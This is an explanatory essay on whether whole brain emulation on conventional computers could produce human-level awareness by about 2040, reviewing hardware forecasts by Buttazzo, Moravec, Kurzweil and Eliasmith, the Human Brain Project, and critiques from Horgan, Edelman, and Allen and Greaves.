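# Can brain emulation on conventional computers produce human-level awareness by about 2040?

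## What the question asks

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a brain into software in enough detail that the software behaves as the brain does, and for the same internal reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes the basic procedure as scanning a particular brain, building a software model of its structure, and running the model on suitable hardware. A bolder forecast is that by about 2040, a human brain emulated on ordinary digital computers would be aware in the way a person is.

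Earlier versions of the forecast gave earlier dates. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial brain*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected emulation on conventional machines by 2025, and Henry Markram, who directed a brain-simulation effort called the Blue Brain Project, made a similar claim for 2020. In *Artificial Consciousness*, the computer scientist Giorgio Buttazzo (2001) arrived at 2029 by estimating that a model of the human brain would need 5 million gigabytes of memory and extrapolating the growth of personal-computer memory to that figure. On the same curve, a PC bought in 2026 would have a million gigabytes, but typical machines have 16 or 32. Buttazzo called the memory a necessary but not sufficient condition.

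For the answer to be yes, five conditions must all hold by about 2040. A computer must exist that can run a model of a human brain at a usable speed. The model must be detailed enough to include whatever in the brain produces awareness. Somebody must have measured one or more human brains well enough to fill in the model. Neuroscientists must know the rules by which the brain's neurons and synapses respond and change. And the resulting emulation must be aware. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about one in three. The conditions aren't independent, since better measurements would also help to settle the rules, but establishing one of them doesn't establish the other four.

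### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell with branching input fibres, called dendrites, and an output fibre, called an axon. At rest, it keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. If it crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open in a chain reaction, and the voltage jumps and falls back within about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, either travels down the axon at roughly full strength or doesn't happen, so much of the information lies in when and how often a neuron fires.

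At the end of the axon, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it usually triggers the release of a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Other chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, can spread more widely and change how whole populations of neurons respond.

Synapses also change with use. Under one well-studied rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. Neurons grow new connections and prune old ones too. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and think that learning and memory depend on it. A map of a brain's wiring, called a connectome, therefore shows the wiring only as it was at one moment.

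A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Schons uses this figure in *Building Brains on a Computer*, as does most of the field. The number of synapses is much less certain. *Oamenii de știință se pregătesc să simuleze creierul uman pe supercomputerul european*, a Romanian news report from Antena 3 on a German simulation project, gives 100 trillion connections among 20 billion neurons for the cerebral cortex alone. Schons describes a model with 600 synapses per neuron as having five to ten times too few, which implies roughly 260 to 520 trillion for the whole brain, so 100 trillion is best read as a minimum.

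Modellers simulate a neuron by writing an equation for it. The simplest model in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has a single voltage V that obeys τ·dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I. Input current I flows through the membrane's resistance R and raises the voltage, while τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. This model is called a "point neuron" because it has no spatial structure. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Schons estimates that even a simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable parameters, and modellers have to find the right value for each.

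### Simulation and emulation

Many writers use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, distinguishes them. A simulation matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

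Sandberg and Bostrom had already offered a strict version. In it, a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if their outputs agree within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a brain would pass even the simulation test if it were applied literally, because three neurons are enough to produce chaos, and chaotic systems that start almost alike soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model's future would be one the original might have had.

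Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the author's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace or report that there was none. More training on the diary would not solve this, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, accordingly classes today's large language models as very successful simulations, so their ability to converse convincingly is not evidence that emulation is near.

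An emulation has to copy the brain "at a chosen level" because a model that tracked every molecule would be hopelessly large. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that a brain's state includes ion concentrations, receptor densities and the chemical tags on its proteins. Emulation is practical only if the fine detail averages out at some level, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A laser has this property, so physicists can predict the beam without following each atom, but turbulent water doesn't, because its small eddies keep disturbing the large ones. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at their 2007 workshop, most put the brain's cut-off somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cell compartments. Those experts were already interested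 in the project, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues set a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", and count any model below it as only a simulation. Their companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists the criteria. Schons's guide for lay readers describes a stricter standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation.

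| Feature | Minimal brain emulation | Biologically faithful emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including cells other than neurons |
| Neuron model | Point neurons or better | Detailed multi-compartment neurons |
| Timing | Scale of neuronal spiking | Milliseconds |
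| Plasticity | Not listed | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulators | Not listed | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not listed | Virtual body |

(The survey's text counts a model as "whole brain" at 90 percent of the neurons. The website asks for 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume.)

The minimal list surprisingly omits plasticity. A model with fixed synapses could qualify without being able to learn a new name. It would then fall short of what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation, which has the full human capacity to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that meeting the minimal requirements does not show how accurate a model is. People with severe amnesia suggest that a brain could still be aware without being able to form lasting memories.

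### What "human-level awareness" can mean

People arguing about machine awareness often switch between three meanings of the word. The first is subjective experience, such as how a toothache feels or coffee tastes. *Can AI Dream?*, citing the philosopher Ned Block, describes this as "what it is like to be" in a particular state. The second is self-monitoring, the ability to track and report one's own states. The third is human-level performance, the ability to do what people do. The forecast is about subjective experience, which neither of the other two guarantees.

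A laptop monitors and reports its own temperature and battery level, but hardly anyone thinks it feels warmth. Performance also seems possible without experience. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov said that at times he felt he was playing a person, but Buttazzo thought the machine had no more understanding than a television has of its pictures. Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?* extends this idea to machines that equal human intelligence in general without matching human experience. Experience may also occur without self-monitoring or useful performance. A newborn baby plausibly feels pain long before it can describe itself or do anything useful, and a dreamer can have vivid experiences without noticing that they are dreams.

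An emulation could likewise do what a person does without having a person's experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "social role-fit emulation", which can do a human job and perhaps pass for a particular person among acquaintances, from a "mind emulation", which has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original brain's. They say it isn't obvious how the two relate, and set both aside. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness. So two of the most detailed technical surveys of brain emulation don't address the last condition in the forecast, human-level awareness.

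Asking an emulation whether it is aware would not settle the question. A person says "I am aware" because of events in the brain, and a faithful emulation would reproduce those events, and therefore the sentence, whether or not it felt anything. Sandberg and Bostrom think that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that the same mental state can exist in different materials, but a sceptic could accept every recording and conversation and still disagree.

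A generic human mind, with no particular person's memories, would satisfy the "human-level" part of the forecast. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since scientists will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals.

### Two kinds of missing algorithm

People who doubt the forecast often say that the algorithms are missing. They may mean that nobody knows the rules by which a given neuron turns its inputs into spikes, or by which a given synapse strengthens during learning. Or they may mean that nobody knows the higher-level algorithms a brain uses to plan or to understand a sentence.

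Emulation is attractive largely because it might not require a theory of the mind. On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, the builders need a database of the brain's parts and the "local update rules" that determine how its state changes from one moment to the next. If rhythmic firing across the cortex turns out to matter for thought, a correct model of the cells will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows what it is for. Sandberg and Bostrom add that some understanding of function is still needed to tell which data are relevant and to test whether the model works.

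The ambiguity can make people who are answering different questions seem to disagree. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Bostrom was answering a question about computers as capable as the brain, by whatever route, and called progress in algorithms harder to predict than progress in hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) is about models of brains, and it identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of both hardware and algorithms. Even for brain models, more data will not help much if the equations have the wrong form. For example, a modeller who has measured a synapse's strength still needs a learning rule to predict how that strength will change.

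### Conventional hardware and Moore's law

Conventional hardware means clocked digital processors that fetch their data from a separate memory. It includes the general-purpose chips in a laptop (CPUs) and the highly parallel ones that run most AI (GPUs), but not quantum computers, living tissue, or neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the layout and behaviour of neurons. The restriction matters for awareness as well as speed, because some people who doubt that a program could be conscious are less doubtful about a machine with brain-like physical parts. Buttazzo (2008), in *Artificial consciousness*, thinks the distinction doesn't matter, because a calculator program does the same sums as a pocket calculator. If consciousness is a product of information processing, Buttazzo argues, a program running one step at a time would have it too.

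Hopes for such hardware usually rest on Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Buttazzo and many others give 18 months. From 2026 to 2040, doubling every two years would multiply the count by 128, and doubling every 18 months by about 645. Strictly, the law is about the number of transistors, not how fast a program runs, although people also use the name loosely for any steady exponential gain in computing.

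### Three positions

The most optimistic view is that the remaining problems will be solved once computers are powerful enough, and that an aware emulation will result. Others hold that breakthroughs in neuroscience or algorithms must come first, however fast hardware improves. Still others hold that a conventional computer would not be aware however well it copied a brain. *Duplicating the Brain* describes critics who take this position because they believe consciousness requires the brain's causal powers themselves, not a simulation of them. A person can consistently hold both the second and third views.

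## The case that computing power is enough

Enough computing power might solve the remaining problems in two ways. Engineers could copy a brain part by part without knowing how it thinks, or they could use the computing power to search for the algorithms behind intelligence instead of working them out by hand. Only copying produces an emulation, but searching has worked better so far, and some of the best-known predicted dates depend on it.

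### Copying without understanding

A programmer can write an emulator for an old games console without understanding the games. The programmer reproduces what the console's processor does with each instruction, and the games then run, including ones the programmer has never seen.

The argument for copying a brain works the same way. If a program correctly applies Sandberg and Bostrom's local update rules to every neuron and synapse, memories, moods and spoken sentences should appear in the model without anyone programming them, because the same steps produce them in a brain.

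Buttazzo extends this to consciousness, using a comparison with ants from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. An ant colony builds an elaborate nest although no ant has the design in mind. Buttazzo thinks consciousness likewise comes from the cooperation of neurons that are not themselves conscious. If so, a programmer who accurately reproduced the neurons and their connections would also produce consciousness, without needing a theory of it.

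More computing power also helps make up for some gaps in scientific knowledge. Neuroscientists don't know how much detail a model needs, but with a big enough computer they can include more than is probably necessary. If it's unclear whether the branching shape of a dendrite matters, the model can include the branches. Builders could also run a model millions of times with different settings and keep those that best match recordings from real neurons.

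The computer might not have to run as fast as a brain. Buttazzo finds it hard to say whether consciousness depends on speed, but suspects that it doesn't, since a slower machine computes the same results. Someone whose neurons all slowed down together would perhaps see the world as a speeded-up film and still be aware. If so, a computer a hundred times slower than a brain could run an aware emulation, though it would take 100 days to produce one day of the emulation's experience.

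The argument assumes that the brain has a known equivalent of the console's instruction set. Engineers designed the console's processor and know what each instruction does, but nobody has such a list for neurons. Adding detail doesn't solve this problem, because somebody has to measure or guess the properties of each added ion channel. In a 2025 article excerpted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, the neuroscientist accepts that a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades, but thinks the map alone would accomplish little.

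Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a society of emulated people, still thinks emulation is the quicker route to computers as capable as the brain. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that they would arrive within a century or so if emulation succeeded, and in two to four centuries if it didn't. His timeline for emulation is much looser than "by about 2040".

### Letting computers find the algorithms

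In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster computers. For example, a vision program could follow a white line at 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) and a road at 100 MIPS.

Faster machines also changed how people wrote the programs. In the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, text-reading software used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and the best programs of 1998 learned all their letter shapes that way. A learning program can compare its input with a huge range of hypotheses and adjust far more settings than a person could. Faster hardware therefore replaced some of the insight previously required from programmers.

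This was an unpopular opinion when Moravec started out. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough. McCarthy believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and jokingly put the number at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec replied in *Ripples and Puddles* that McCarthy's view of the computers might be plausible for reasoning but was preposterous for sight and hearing. Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm the machines of the time whatever program they ran.

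In Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson objected that if the speed of a typical researcher's computer sets the pace of progress, a government could accelerate AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everybody else. This sounds absurd because people also contribute ideas. Those ideas accumulated over the same decades in which computers got faster, so a graph of AI performance against hardware can't separate the effect of ideas from the effect of hardware. Moravec replied in part that early AI went wrong because its founders tried to copy only the conscious part of human thought, while most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second.

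Later events have supported Moravec on this point. By 2015, after a large neural network had done very well at recognising images, some researchers were arguing that a standard training method would suffice if the network was big enough. The philosopher and engineer Chris Eliasmith reported this view in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015) but was not convinced. Large language models have since made the researchers' view look much stronger, at least as a claim about performance.

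The case is weaker for awareness. A search selects programs only for producing the right outputs, so the result is likely to be a simulation rather than an emulation, and expecting it to be aware requires a further argument.

### Buttazzo's calculation

Buttazzo reached the date of 2029 by starting from 10¹² neurons with about 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁵ synapses in total. If the strength of each synapse is stored as a 4-byte number, the synapses need 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 4 million gigabytes. Buttazzo rounded this up to 5 million to leave room for the neurons' outputs and other internal states.

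The typical memory of a personal computer had grown tenfold every four years since 1980, which means that it doubled about every 14 months. Buttazzo fitted this equation to the trend:

bytes = 10^((year − 1966)/4)

It gives 1 megabyte for 1990 and 100 megabytes for 1998, as it should. Turned round, it becomes:

year = 1966 + 4 × log₁₀(bytes)

The logarithm of 5 × 10¹⁵ is about 15.7, and four times that is 62.8. Adding 1966 gives 2028.8, hence 2029.

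Buttazzo's figure for neurons is about 12 times the modern count of 86 billion, and his figure for synapses is perhaps two to four times too high. Neither error matters much, because the predicted date depends on the logarithm of the number of synapses, and halving that number makes the date only 14 months earlier. The growth rate of memory matters far more. Typical PC memory grew tenfold every 11 to 13 years, from 100 megabytes in 1998 to 16 or 32 gigabytes in 2026. If it continued at that pace, a PC would reach 5 million gigabytes in the 2080s or 2090s.

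Memory in typical PCs had already fallen behind the trend when Buttazzo republished the calculation in 2008 with the same equation and predicted year. The equation implied that a typical PC would have about 32 gigabytes by then, but most had 2 to 4.

Buttazzo's calculation assumes that a network must be at least as complex as a human brain to be self-aware, on the grounds that simpler brains don't seem to produce conscious thought. That assumption is doubtful if awareness means subjective experience, since a dog presumably feels pain. The date also depended on memory continuing to grow after Moore's law ended, which chip companies then expected to happen in 15 or 20 years. Buttazzo thought that three-dimensional chips, optical computing or quantum computing would probably take over.

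Most importantly, progress also depended on theories of neural networks and on the basic biology of the mind, and Buttazzo considered it impossible to estimate precisely when those would be ready. The 2008 paper describes the wait for a self-aware machine as the time needed to understand how the brain functions, develop a mathematical model of it and build a system that works that way. People who quote 2029 as the year computers become conscious leave out most of this argument, which does not claim that enough memory alone would produce awareness.

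### Moravec, Kurzweil and Eliasmith

Moravec estimated the brain's speed by comparing a well-understood part of it, the retina, with a computer program that does the same job. The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres run from it to the brain, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS).

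The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100,000 gigabytes. He checked the computing figure against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess.

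The check is weak, because nobody has measured what fraction of a brain chess uses. The extrapolation from the retina also assumes that the rest of the brain does a similar amount of computing per cubic centimetre. Moravec's estimates had been rising. In the early 1970s, he got 10¹² operations per second by counting switching events. In the 1980s, he got 10¹³ by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

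More important for emulation, Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time, not to copy a brain. His total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Somebody has to know what job the neurons do before writing these programs, or else a learning algorithm has to find it.

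To estimate a date, Moravec looked at how much computing $1,000 would buy. That amount had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that rate, he expected machines suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. By 2004, his estimate was about 2030.

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, because Kurzweil counted the calculations at every connection, while Moravec counted only those needed for the useful result. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil assumed that computing power would double every 12 months and predicted that a personal computer would reach this capacity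 around 2020. He expected the software to take longer. As late as 2017, he told IEEE Spectrum that by 2029 computers would match and then quickly exceed people in the areas where people were still better.

If computers double in speed every year, a 200-fold difference in estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain changes the forecast date by less than eight years. This is why very different estimates led to similar forecasts. The agreement between the forecasts is no reason for confidence in them, because they relied on the same assumption about growth.

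Eliasmith forecast slower progress, expecting artificial agents that move, adapt and think much like people within about fifty years, or by around 2065. Eliasmith assumed that the number of neurons a computer can simulate in real time would double every 18 months, or grow roughly tenfold every five years. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gave IEEE Spectrum a similar rate for the falling cost of computing, and traced it back 75 years to the first working program-controlled computer.

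His starting point was Spaun, a brain model that can perform eight tasks, including counting and copying handwritten digits. Spaun has about 6.5 million model neurons, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019). If that number grew tenfold every five years, it would take a little over 20 years to reach the human brain's 86 billion. Eliasmith also points out that real neurons are more sophisticated than the ones people usually simulate.

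Eliasmith only partly supports the view that computing power is enough. In 2015, he thought slow computers were the main thing holding back models like Spaun, and he saw no major conceptual roadblock ahead. But he also thought further work on control, learning and biological cognition would be important. He expected conventional computers to hit a power barrier that would make simulation on this scale unaffordable even in fifty years, so he put his hopes in neuromorphic chips.

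### How the hardware predictions turned out

| Forecast | What it required | Assumed doubling time | Date | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttazzo | 5 million gigabytes of memory in a PC | About 14 months | 2029 | Typical PCs are more than 150,000 times short |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ instructions per second and 100,000 gigabytes for about $1,000 | 12 months | 2020s | Speed roughly achieved, memory thousands of times short |
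| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in a PC | 12 months | About 2020 | Missed by a factor of hundreds |
| Eliasmith | Hardware and theory for humanlike agents | 18 months | About 2065 | Not yet due |

Moravec's prediction came closest. In 2022, the chip company Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 4090, for $1,599, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 money. Its peak speed is about 83 trillion operations per second, close to Moravec's 100 trillion. However, it gets near that peak only on programs that do many similar calculations at once. Kurzweil's figure is about 240 times the card's peak speed.

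The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, about 4,000 times less than Moravec thought a brain would need. Processor speed has grown much faster than memory, whereas Moravec expected computers to keep their historical ratio of about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. Limited memory is a particular problem for brain simulation because a model has to store every synapse.

The largest machines have done better than the cheap ones. Moravec predicted in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within ten years, and in 2008 IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times his requirement. Frontier, a US government supercomputer opened in 2022, is about fifty times faster than Kurzweil's figure and has more memory than Buttazzo thought necessary. On current trends, using a top machine instead of a PC brings the date forward by more than half a century,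 whereas Buttazzo expected a difference of only a few years.

Supercomputers have for years had the computing power these forecasters said was needed. No human emulation followed, and Kurzweil's earlier date of 2025 for one has passed. Proponents can fairly reply that Moravec's estimate was too low for a real copy, or that researchers couldn't use a supercomputer for long enough to find the right algorithms. The first reply is probably correct. But if so, the arrival of a "brain-equivalent" computer means little, because the equivalence depends on which brain functions the estimate included.

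### Promises of a simulated human brain

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. According to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the work won the Gordon Bell prize, a leading award in high-performance computing. Modha's team projected that a supercomputer could run a human-scale model at close to real time by about 2019.

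As early as 2012, IBM researchers ran a model with more neurons than a human brain, though about 1,500 times slower than real time. The neurons were highly simplified and their wiring wasn't a copy of anyone's brain, so the model was a success for computer engineering but provides little evidence about minds.

Markram made the bolder promise in July 2009, when he told the TED Global conference in Oxford that a human brain was not impossible to build and that "we can do it in 10 years", as Fildes reported for the BBC in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. Later that year, he called Modha's paper a hoax. Ten years after his promise, Markram had not built an artificial brain, as Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019) noted.

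Markram had once been much more cautious. In Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said the Blue Brain Project might not be finished "in our lifetime". It's hard to see what development in neuroscience could have shortened his estimate to a decade. Money may be part of the explanation. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Nature that it wasn't clear the European Union would have funded Markram's next project, the Human Brain Project, without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Scientific American reprinted the Nature article in 2023 as *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

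The Human Brain Project started in 2013 and, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, aimed to simulate the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023. In 2014, Markram and two colleagues on its executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in 2015 the project's board disbanded the committee. Scientific American reported that the project had expected €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

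The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain, but it produced useful science. Its researchers combined three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain structures into an atlas and identified six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. They built EBRAINS, an online collection of data and simulation tools. They also started a trial with 356 epilepsy patients in 11 French hospitals to test whether a model based on a patient's brain scans could help surgeons find where seizures begin. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports more than 3,000 publications and 92 patent filings.

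Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) were enthusiastic about these results in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an evaluation for the European Commission. But they took the project's specific objective to be a shared digital infrastructure for brain research, and the project did well by that standard. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who belonged to the project, was less impressed. He told *Nature*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

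The project is an imperfect test of whether computing power is enough. Because it split its money among many laboratories and changed direction several times, a supporter could say that nobody made a concentrated attempt. Still, its most detailed map of a human-scale circuit gives some idea of how much remains to be done. The map covers CA1, a part of the hippocampus important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A whole human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons.

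## The case that understanding has to come first

If supercomputers have been fast enough for years and nobody has emulated a human brain, something other than speed is probably missing. Many critics think it is knowledge of how the brain works. Neuroscientists can't yet explain how a brain represents what it sees or remembers, so they can't tell a programmer exactly what to build. If these critics are right, even an accurate forecast of computer speed is a poor guide to when emulation will succeed, just as a forecast of glass production in 1500 would have been a poor guide to when somebody would invent the telescope.

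### The neural code

The science journalist John Horgan made this argument in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He returned to it in *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* (Scientific American, 2010), a reply to the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, who thought reverse-engineering the brain was becoming more plausible.

Horgan made the same kind of count as Kurzweil but assumed only one spike per second at each synapse, which gave at least 10¹⁵ operations per second. He agreed that computers were approaching this speed, but thought the brain might also process information at many levels below and above the neuron and synapse. If so, the count leaves out an unknown amount of the brain's processing.

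Horgan also pointed out that nobody knows the neural code, the rules that turn spikes into perceptions, memories and decisions. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times in a second. The information might lie in that count, in the gaps between the spikes, or in whether they coincide with spikes from neighbouring cells. A computer uses one fixed machine code, but he thought a brain might use many codes and keep changing them as it learns. According to Discover's *The Myth of Mind Control*, the neuroscientist John Chapin ranks the neural code with the origins of the universe and of life among the great scientific mysteries.

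How the brain encodes information matters even to someone who only wants to copy it. A scribe can copy a manuscript in an unknown language, but will leave out the vowels if they are written as dots above the letters and the scribe mistakes them for dirt. Similarly, a modeller who doesn't know whether information lies in average firing rates, exact timing or the chemistry inside a cell could leave out something that carries it.

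In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem*, Horgan (2008) was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the neural code within the next few decades, because electrodes and brain scanners were improving quickly. That guess is compatible with success by 2040. But he doubted that the code would explain consciousness to everyone's satisfaction. He expected a theory based on it to be like quantum mechanics, which makes very precise predictions but still puzzles people.

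### Every brain is different

Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel prize in 1972 for his work on antibodies and then turned to neuroscience, had a more specific reason to doubt that the brain is a kind of computer. In *Why I don't think the brain is a computer*, he recalled that the variation between brains was "absolutely overwhelming" at every level, from single cells and synapses to whole regions. He thought this variation was essential to how brains work. In his theory, called neural Darwinism, an infant's neurons form a large and varied set of connections, and experience then removes the useless ones. As he told Kruglinski (2009), in *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*, even conjoined twins end up with different brains.

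The theory also emphasises what Edelman called re-entry. Huge numbers of two-way connections link most regions of the brain, so each region keeps altering the activity of the others. Seth (2014), in *Darwin's neuroscientist*, quotes Edelman's remark that brains don't work with "logic and a clock". Horgan recalled in Scientific American's *My Testy Encounter with the Late, Great Gerald Edelman* that Edelman also insisted a satisfactory theory of the brain requires a satisfactory theory of its anatomy.

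Variation between people is a serious problem for building a generic human emulation from many people's data. One person's brain might inhibit a circuit with 1,000 weak synapses, each of strength 1, while another's uses 100 strong ones, each of strength 10. The total strength is 1,000 in both. A model built from the averages would have 550 synapses of strength 5.5, for a total of about 3,000. That is three times as much inhibition as in either brain, and the model might not work at all, even though every measurement was correct. Measuring one brain completely would avoid the problem, but that is much harder than pooling partial measurements from many.

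Edelman nevertheless expected scientists to build a conscious machine someday, and he told Kruglinski that a computer can simulate a brain. His institute had built a model with a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, with connections based on the anatomy of a cat's brain. It fired continually without any input and produced rhythms like those of a real cortex.

At a meeting in 2006, Edelman listed ten steps towards a conscious machine. Krichmar (2021) reconstructed them from his notes and memory in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*. The list starts with re-entrant connections and a model of the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The machine then needs signals such as hunger, fear and reward to guide its learning, a body, control of its movements, and memory that carries over from one task to another. Communication, thought and language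 come next. The final step is called "kindergarten", because Edelman believed that consciousness depends on an individual's experience and that nobody could load all of that experience at the start.

Computing power is only a side note to the list. Krichmar agrees that it was a constraint in 2006 and still was in 2021, but he also thought nobody had adequately addressed any of the ten steps. Language models have since become far better at language and at carrying knowledge between tasks. But beyond fluent conversation, Edelman wanted a machine that could accurately report its own state, based on a sense of its body and of itself.

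Edelman planned to build a new kind of mind, and he told Kruglinski that he would not try to emulate a living species. An emulator could skip early learning by copying an adult brain, but would have to measure everything that experience had changed in it.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) that the missing knowledge would arrive slowly. They were criticizing Kurzweil's prediction that AI would far surpass human intelligence by 2045.

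Faster hardware is useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get that software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that *The Complexity Brake* reproduces, they say that understanding a natural system more deeply typically requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Synapses are a good example. A modeller might start by giving each synapse a single strength, but experiments then show that the strength depends on the order in which the two neurons fire, and that neuromodulators can change this effect. Each discovery adds something else to measure. Allen and Greaves thought the variation between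 neurons made the problem worse, since understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

Allen and Greaves said that even a good scan of the brain needs to be combined with knowledge of how the parts behave. They gave the example of a bird, whose complete anatomical diagram would not be enough to simulate its flight (Big Think, *Reaching the Singularity*). Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand, but Allen and Greaves hadn't demanded a theory of the mind.

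Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in the same magazine with *Kurzweil Responds*. He began by complaining that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and had ignored its arguments. His most interesting point was an estimate, based on the genome, of how much information the brain's design contains. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which he rounded to 800 million bytes. Because much of this is repetitive, he estimated that it would compress to 50 million bytes. About half of that would describe the brain, giving a design of 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

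Spread over 100 trillion synapses, 25 million bytes of genetic information comes to two bits per million synapses, so the genome must rely heavily on repeated patterns and general rules for growth. This answers the claim that evolution has separately shaped every structure in the brain, and it means that understanding one pattern could explain a great deal of tissue.

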